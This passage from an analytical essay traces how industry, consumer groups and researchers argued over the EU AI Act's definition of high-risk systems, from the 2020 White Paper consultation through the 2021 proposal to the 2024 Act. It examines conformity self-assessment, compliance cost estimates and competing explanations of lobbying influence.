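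| AmCham EU | Focus on specific use | Only some biometric identification | Consider context | Yes | Often sufficient |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Against classifying whole sectors | — | Yes | Yes | Review before adding rules |
| CCIA | Keep | Only some biometric identification | — | — | Apply properly before adding rules |

### The case for wider rules

BEUC agreed that riskier systems should face stricter rules. Its main objection was to regulating only high-risk systems, which it thought would leave consumers without enough protection. It wanted some basic duties, such as transparency, to apply to all AI, and more duties to apply as the potential for harm increased.

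BEUC's approach would have made the argument over the definition of high-risk less important. Under the White Paper's plan, a company that persuaded the Commission to remove its product from the high-risk category would avoid all the new requirements, whereas under BEUC's it would still have had basic duties. But providers of harmless software would also have had to comply, which was the kind of burden that companies said small firms could not afford.

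BEUC's examples included algorithms that recommend videos, arrange social media feeds and personalise services. A single recommendation may do little damage, but BEUC was concerned about large-scale commercial surveillance and its influence on people's choices. It cited a survey commissioned by its German member, in which 75% of consumers saw automated decisions as a risk if the data and principles behind them were unclear. The survey measured public concern rather than how often such decisions cause harm.

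BEUC also disagreed with industry about how to assess risk. It wanted assessments to cover a system's whole life and its effects on society as well as individuals. It also wanted enforcement authorities to propose the methods, and outsiders to be able to verify and challenge the results. DIGITALEUROPE thought developers and deployers were best placed to assess the risks, and wanted their findings to determine which obligations applied. A company could then have influenced its own obligations even after the law had classified its system as high-risk.

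SHERPA, a research project on the ethics of AI, also expressed concern about the proposed framework for assessing high-risk applications. It warned as well that AI could affect the distribution of wealth and power (SHERPA, 2020). A test that considers one use at a time may miss such effects, since they can result from many systems that each seem fairly harmless.

### The summer 2020 feedback

Organisations could comment on the Commission's policy options from 23 July to 10 September. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the options ranged from leaving the law unchanged to setting binding criteria for all AI applications.

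CCIA's main aims changed little, but it became more protective of the White Paper's two-part test once the alternative was a much wider law. In June it had asked for a better definition. In September, CCIA (2020) asked for a "clear and narrow" one and defended the test, which it called the Commission's "initial, thoughtful direction". It opposed extending the law to all AI or to the open-ended category of automated decision-making.

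CCIA's wording was stronger in September than in June, but this does not prove that its position had hardened, because the June text was a short press statement and the September one a formal response. CCIA also discussed remote biometric identification in more detail in September. It accepted that some uses could be high-risk but warned against regulating the technology as a whole, since facial recognition could also help find missing people or secure a smartphone. The smartphone example is weak because unlocking a phone involves checking one face against a stored record, not identifying strangers at a distance.

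Other trade associations took similar positions:

- Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry association, preferred voluntary measures combined with rules for high-risk AI. It wanted the Commission to look for gaps in the laws of the high-risk sectors and fill them by developing those laws further.
- In JBCE's *Feedback to Inception Impact Assessment on AI* (2020), an association of Japanese companies in Europe asked for regulation of high-risk AI only, with industry working out the detailed requirements.
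- AFME (2020), which represents banks and other financial firms, repeated views from its earlier response, in which it had also proposed a revised definition of AI.

SHERPA (2020) also largely kept its position, repeating its call for mandatory EU rules that prioritised human rights. Organisations seem to have responded to the new options by restating their earlier preferences, and there is little sign that industry and its critics moved closer together.

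### How business compared with other respondents

Individual submissions can't show whether the best-known companies were typical. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used the consultation's multiple-choice answers to compare business with other groups. Of the 1,216 contributions, it excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. The remaining 505 respondents included some foreign organisations that had given an EU address.

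The researchers calculated two scores from 1 to 5. The first averaged six answers about concerns, such as threats to safety, discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. The second averaged six answers about the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about the system, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. On the second score, 4 meant "important" and 5 meant "very important".

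| Respondents | Number in sample | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The scores are estimates from statistical models based on roughly 410 to 430 respondents, depending on how many people skipped questions. Business scored lower than every other group on both measures, and the differences in concern were statistically significant. But its average support for mandatory requirements was still above "important", so the companies that took part were not, on the whole, asking for AI to be free of binding rules.

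Technology firms' views differed little from those of other businesses. Their support for requirements was 4.06, against 4.22 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about 0.4 points less concerned about AI, but the evidence for this was weak. There were only 52 technology respondents, and their views varied considerably.

Business support also seems to have depended on the strength of a country's commercial AI sector. The predicted score was about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors and about 4.1 in those with the strongest. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that companies in countries with stronger sectors had more to gain from permissive rules. They are cautious about applying the results to organisations that did not respond, because respondents chose to take part.

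A more important limitation for the dispute over high-risk systems is that the study's second score measures how important respondents thought the requirements were, not how many systems they wanted the law to cover. A company could score 5 by giving all six requirements the top mark, yet want them to apply to only a handful of medical devices. Another company that wanted moderate requirements for thousands of products might score 4.

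In the questionnaire that AmCham EU completed, the Commission asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications and whether respondents agreed with the White Paper's way of identifying them. Tallberg and colleagues did not include these answers in their scores. High support for mandatory requirements is therefore consistent with the companies' own submissions, in which they accepted rules for high-risk AI but tried to limit what the term covered.

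## The April 2021 proposal: which requests it met, and how industry responded

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed a law whose mandatory requirements applied almost entirely to high-risk systems. The White Paper had suggested this approach, and most companies had accepted it. During the consultation, Google's Kent Walker said the company appreciated the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach", according to Business Insider India's *Google responds to European Commission's call for responsible AI*.

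The table compares the main requests with the proposal.

| Request in 2020 | Who made it | April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit mandatory requirements to high-risk systems | Most companies and associations | Met, apart from transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems |
| Keep the sector condition | Facebook, DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA | Not met |
| Classify specific uses, not whole sectors | AmCham EU, US Chamber of Commerce | Met |
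| Consider the probability of harm | DIGITALEUROPE, US Chamber of Commerce | Met |
| Weigh the benefits of AI | DIGITALEUROPE, US Chamber of Commerce and others | Not met |
| Narrow the definition of AI | Google | Not met |
| Rely on existing laws | All | Partly met: product-safety checks stayed, but a new law covered every sector |
| Treat only some remote biometric identification as high-risk | AmCham EU, CCIA | Not met |
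| Let providers assess their own systems | Business respondents, as their second choice | Met for most Annex III uses |

Some requests mattered more than others, so the number met is a poor measure of influence. Companies probably cared most about the rules on classification and checks, because these determined which products faced new duties and whether someone outside the company had to approve them.

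### From the two-part test to a list of uses

The proposal dropped the White Paper's two-part test. A system could now be high-risk in either of two ways:

- It was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed a third-party assessment under EU product-safety law. These laws cover medical devices, lifts, machinery and toys, among other things.
- Its intended use appeared in Annex III. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice.

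In the text that the Council of the EU circulated for comments, only one article of the proposal, on reviewing the law, applied to AI in cars, aircraft and some other vehicles. The requirements for this AI would instead come through later changes to the vehicles' own safety laws.

The White Paper had treated recruitment as an exception to its list of high-risk sectors, whereas the 2021 proposal included it in a list of high-risk uses. That list did not include hospital appointment software, the White Paper's example of a harmless system.

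In its impact assessment, the European Commission explained that knowing the broad sector did little to help identify risky uses. Document management may be low-risk even in the justice system, and an AI application in an apparently safe sector may be dangerous. This reasoning favoured the positions of AmCham EU and the US Chamber over those of Facebook and CCIA. It also went against the European Parliament, which had wanted complete lists of both risky sectors and risky uses.

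To draw up Annex III, officials started with 132 uses of AI from a draft report by international standards bodies and added others from Parliament, the consultation and further research. The ten criteria they applied included the extent of the harm, whether people could opt out, whether the outcome was reversible and how far existing law already prevented the harm, but not the benefits of AI.

The resulting list largely overlapped with Parliament's, but officials left out some of its suggestions. They thought existing law adequately covered algorithmic trading, brokering, taxation and emissions control, and left election campaigns to the planned Digital Services Act and e-privacy rules. They also considered banning the exploitative profiling and micro-targeting of voters and consumers, but decided that the Digital Services Act and existing law dealt with these practices. This presumably suited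 Facebook, which earned its money from targeted advertising, but the Commission's reasoning could explain the decision without any lobbying.

The Commission could add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. The new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore have added another kind of recruitment software, but not the video recommendation systems that worried BEUC. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) asked for a broader power to add systems.

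The European Commission promised an impact assessment, a broad consultation and a transition period before any change to the list. This was close to the procedure DIGITALEUROPE had requested in 2020.

### How many systems the Commission expected to cover

Accounts of the expected share of high-risk systems differ. Schyns puts it at 10–15% of all AI, while *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022) gives 10%. The European Commission's impact assessment gives "no more than 5% to 15%".

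Officials did not get this figure by counting systems. They reasoned that high-risk uses were exceptional, and noted that lawmakers had not yet settled the list. The figure was therefore a rough assumption, but the cost estimate depended on it:

1. Officials assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add about €6,000–7,000, or 4–5%.
2. They applied this percentage to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI for 2025, €65 billion. If the law had covered every system, compliance would have cost about €3 billion.
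3. They took 5–15% of that amount and rounded the result to between €100 million and €500 million.

On the same assumptions, if 30% of systems had been high-risk, the cost would have been about €900 million. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the definition of high-risk was too broad to fit the Commission's percentage and asked Parliament's staff for a substitute assessment.

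Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a higher estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) traces part of the gap to quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it develops and tests its products. Mueller included the cost of setting one up, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including the cost would be "misleading". That argument is more convincing for a medical device manufacturer than for a start-up selling recruitment software. But Mueller agreed that the dispute depended on how many systems would be high-risk.

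The European Commission found that more than three quarters of companies in the 2020 consultation did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation.

### Who would check a high-risk system

The White Paper had envisaged a role for independent testing centres and for assessment bodies that member states would designate. Some trade associations, including CCIA, feared delays. CompTIA, an American technology association, predicted "a significant backlog for the newly established testing centers" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *What Survives Legalisation?*).

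The consultation's multiple-choice answers show how common this preference was. According to the European Commission, 62% of respondents supported combining checks before and after sale, 28% supported third-party assessment of high-risk systems and 21% supported self-assessment. The combination was every group's first choice, but that does not settle who should do the check before sale. Business respondents' second choice was self-assessment, ahead of an external check.

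There is less evidence of what companies said in private. Schyns reports that earlier research found that large technology companies lobbied the Commission for self-assessment during the drafting, but the summary does not identify the meetings. Technology companies had also adopted voluntary ethical principles in response to concerns about AI. This would have helped them argue that they could be trusted to check their own systems, although such principles do not show that a particular product meets a legal requirement.

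The proposal largely adopted self-assessment for Annex III. A software firm that sold a bank a program for screening CVs would have gone through these steps:

1. The firm finds recruitment in Annex III, so its program is high-risk.
2. It makes the program meet the requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also sets up a quality management system.
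3. Its own staff check the program and the firm's procedures against the law. No independent body has to see the results.
4. The firm signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that appears on many products sold in the EU, and registers the program in a public database.
5. After the sale, it monitors how the program performs. National authorities can demand documents, data and source code, order the firm to withdraw the program, or fine it. A substantial change to the program requires a new assessment.

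The third step would have been different for a company selling a system that identifies faces in a railway station. An independent body would have audited the company's quality management system and reviewed the technical documentation, unless the company had followed harmonised standards and chosen to assess itself. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

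The European Commission assumed that many of these standards would be ready within three to four years, about when the law would begin to apply. If they had been, providers of remote biometric identification might never have needed an independent check.

The Commission said it relied on self-assessment because regulation was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly and few people had experience of auditing AI. It also did not want to disrupt the third-party assessment that products such as medical devices already went through. The Commission treated remote biometric identification differently because the technology was especially controversial.

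Cost does not seem to have been decisive. The Commission estimated that outside checks on every AI system would cost at most €3 billion. Even if 15% of systems were high-risk, checking all of those would therefore have cost no more than about €450 million.

The shortage of auditors was a reasonable argument for starting with self-assessment but a weaker one for keeping it permanently. The proposal let the Commission extend third-party assessment to other Annex III uses later, so self-assessment did not have to be permanent.

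A more serious objection follows from the Commission's own warning, in its impact assessment, that people might not notice when an opaque AI system violated their rights and would often struggle to prove it. A rejected job applicant, for example, is unlikely to know that a CV-screening program treated some groups unfairly. Authorities that depended on complaints would therefore miss many of the mistakes that providers overlooked or chose to ignore in their own checks.

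More than a hundred NGOs argued that the bans and the duties for high-risk systems did not protect fundamental rights well enough, Schyns reports. Many critics wanted biometric identification banned rather than better checked. *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), by the digital rights network EDRi, built on the network's earlier campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. In the White Paper consultation, 28% of all respondents and 55% of individual citizens had favoured a general ban in public spaces. An independent assessment could establish whether a facial-recognition system worked as the law required, but not whether the police should use it in a station. The proposal addressed that question separately, banning police from using live identification in public places, with some exceptions.

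### Industry's response to the proposal

Trade associations broadly accepted the proposal's structure and asked for changes to its details. In its first assessment, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) called the focus on high-risk uses appropriate but wanted a more precise scope. It also warned that companies would struggle to meet some requirements without harmonised standards.

CIPL, a think tank that works on data policy, was pleased that the proposal included several of its recommendations, and welcomed the focus on high-risk uses instead of whole sectors or the technology itself (CIPL, 2021). Other organisations had made similar requests and the White Paper already took a risk-based approach, so this does not prove that CIPL persuaded the Commission.

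The definition of AI was more contentious. The Commission had based it on a broad definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and added a list of programming techniques that it could update. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national associations jointly complained that almost any software would qualify. Others besides large American companies shared this objection, and BEUC had made a similar point about the White Paper.

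DIGITALEUROPE also asked the Commission to reconsider how it divided duties between providers and deployers. The proposal put most duties on the provider, which knows how it built and tested a system, but the deployer knows more about where and how people use it. For example, if a bank adapted a general text-analysis program to rank job applicants, the original developer might not know that anyone was using it for recruitment.

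Google took up this point during the later debate on general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, Google executive Marian Croak said in April 2022 that the law should distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. Google also told the Commission that it feared Parliament and the Council would expand the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. This suggests that Google found the Commission's version tolerable, though not necessarily that it had helped to write it.

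Microsoft emailed the Commission on 26 April 2021, five days after the proposal was published, to ask for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front" and Europe's position between the United States and China. It also wanted to know which benefits of AI the regulation would support. The passages Schyns quotes from the email contain no request to change a specific provision. The note of Microsoft's July exchange with Viola is no more specific.

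Facebook met Breton's cabinet on 11 October 2021. According to the minutes, the company was already talking to member states and members of Parliament about the Act. Parliament and the Council, not the Commission, would now decide on most changes.

### Other explanations for the proposal

Much of the proposal's structure comes from EU product-safety law, which sets general requirements, leaves the technical details to standards bodies, and lets manufacturers of many products assess conformity themselves. Officials adapting this model to AI would probably have considered self-assessment even if no company had asked for it.

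Product-safety law explains the treatment of the CV-screening program less fully. Third-party assessment is usually reserved for riskier products, and the proposal used that requirement to decide which AI products were high-risk. It also classed Annex III systems as high-risk, but let providers assess most of them themselves. Lobbying could have contributed to this choice, but so could the shortage of qualified auditors.

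The impact assessment offers another explanation. The European Commission compared five options:

- a voluntary label;
- separate laws for particular uses;
- one law for high-risk AI;
- the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems;
- one law with requirements for all AI.

The Commission preferred the fourth option, which was stricter than the targeted approach CCIA had wanted in January 2020 but much narrower than a law covering all AI. A department looking for a compromise could have reached the same result without favouring industry. However, the options were not entirely independent of lobbying, because officials used the consultation answers to assess them.

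National governments also pressed the Commission. In a joint paper in October 2020, ministry representatives from 14 member states called for a voluntary European labelling scheme. The Council and Parliament also supported a label, and about half of the consultation's respondents considered one useful. The Commission still rejected the idea as potentially too complex and costly for small firms, and chose codes of conduct instead. It probably had firm views of its own about the draft, since it turned down an idea with this much support.

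*The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (Justo-Hanani, 2022) also attributes the reform to a combination of global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the preferences of domestic actors. The study used process tracing, a method that reconstructs the steps leading to a decision and compares them with rival explanations. Industry is one of the domestic actors, so its preferences are only part of the explanation.

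Political scientist Regine Paul studied policy documents and interviewed experts from the Commission and the expert group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*. She links the risk-based approach to the Commission's aim of building a competitive common market for AI. If officials already wanted such a market, they and the companies could have independently favoured the same light rules for most systems.

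In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake compared 326 position papers from the White Paper consultation with the adopted Act. Lake used a computer program to search the papers for words linked to themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and governance, then sorted the papers into six groups and measured how closely each group's mix of themes resembled those of the White Paper and the 2024 Act. From the White Paper to the Act, similarity fell most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented groups and least for a group focused on technical governance.

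Lake concludes that demands survive when lawmakers can turn them into enforceable duties, whoever makes them. The thesis is weak evidence that companies lost influence, for several reasons:

- It measures similarity of themes, not agreement. A sentence opposing new regulation and one demanding it could both count towards governance.
- The word "regulation" was one of the search terms for governance. The Act constantly refers to itself as "this Regulation", which may have exaggerated the shift.
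- Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented group, but companies were also prominent in the technical governance group.
- Lake did not analyse the 2021 proposal, despite stating that the patterns "emerge already" in it. The results cannot separate the Commission's choices from later changes by Parliament and the Council.
- The caption of the chart comparing the groups contradicts the text. It describes low or negative values as closer alignment with the Act, while Lake interprets them as lost alignment.

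### What became of the requests

The 2024 Act gave companies some of what the Commission had refused in 2021. A provider can now conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which probably rules out most CV-screening tools. In 2021 the Commission had rejected a broader form of self-classification, arguing that it would leave companies unsure of their duties and raise their costs. The Act also added AI's benefits to the criteria for changing Annex III and kept self-assessment for most of the listed uses. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to remove the duty to register exempted systems and to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses, originally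 due in August 2026, would apply by December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products by August 2028.
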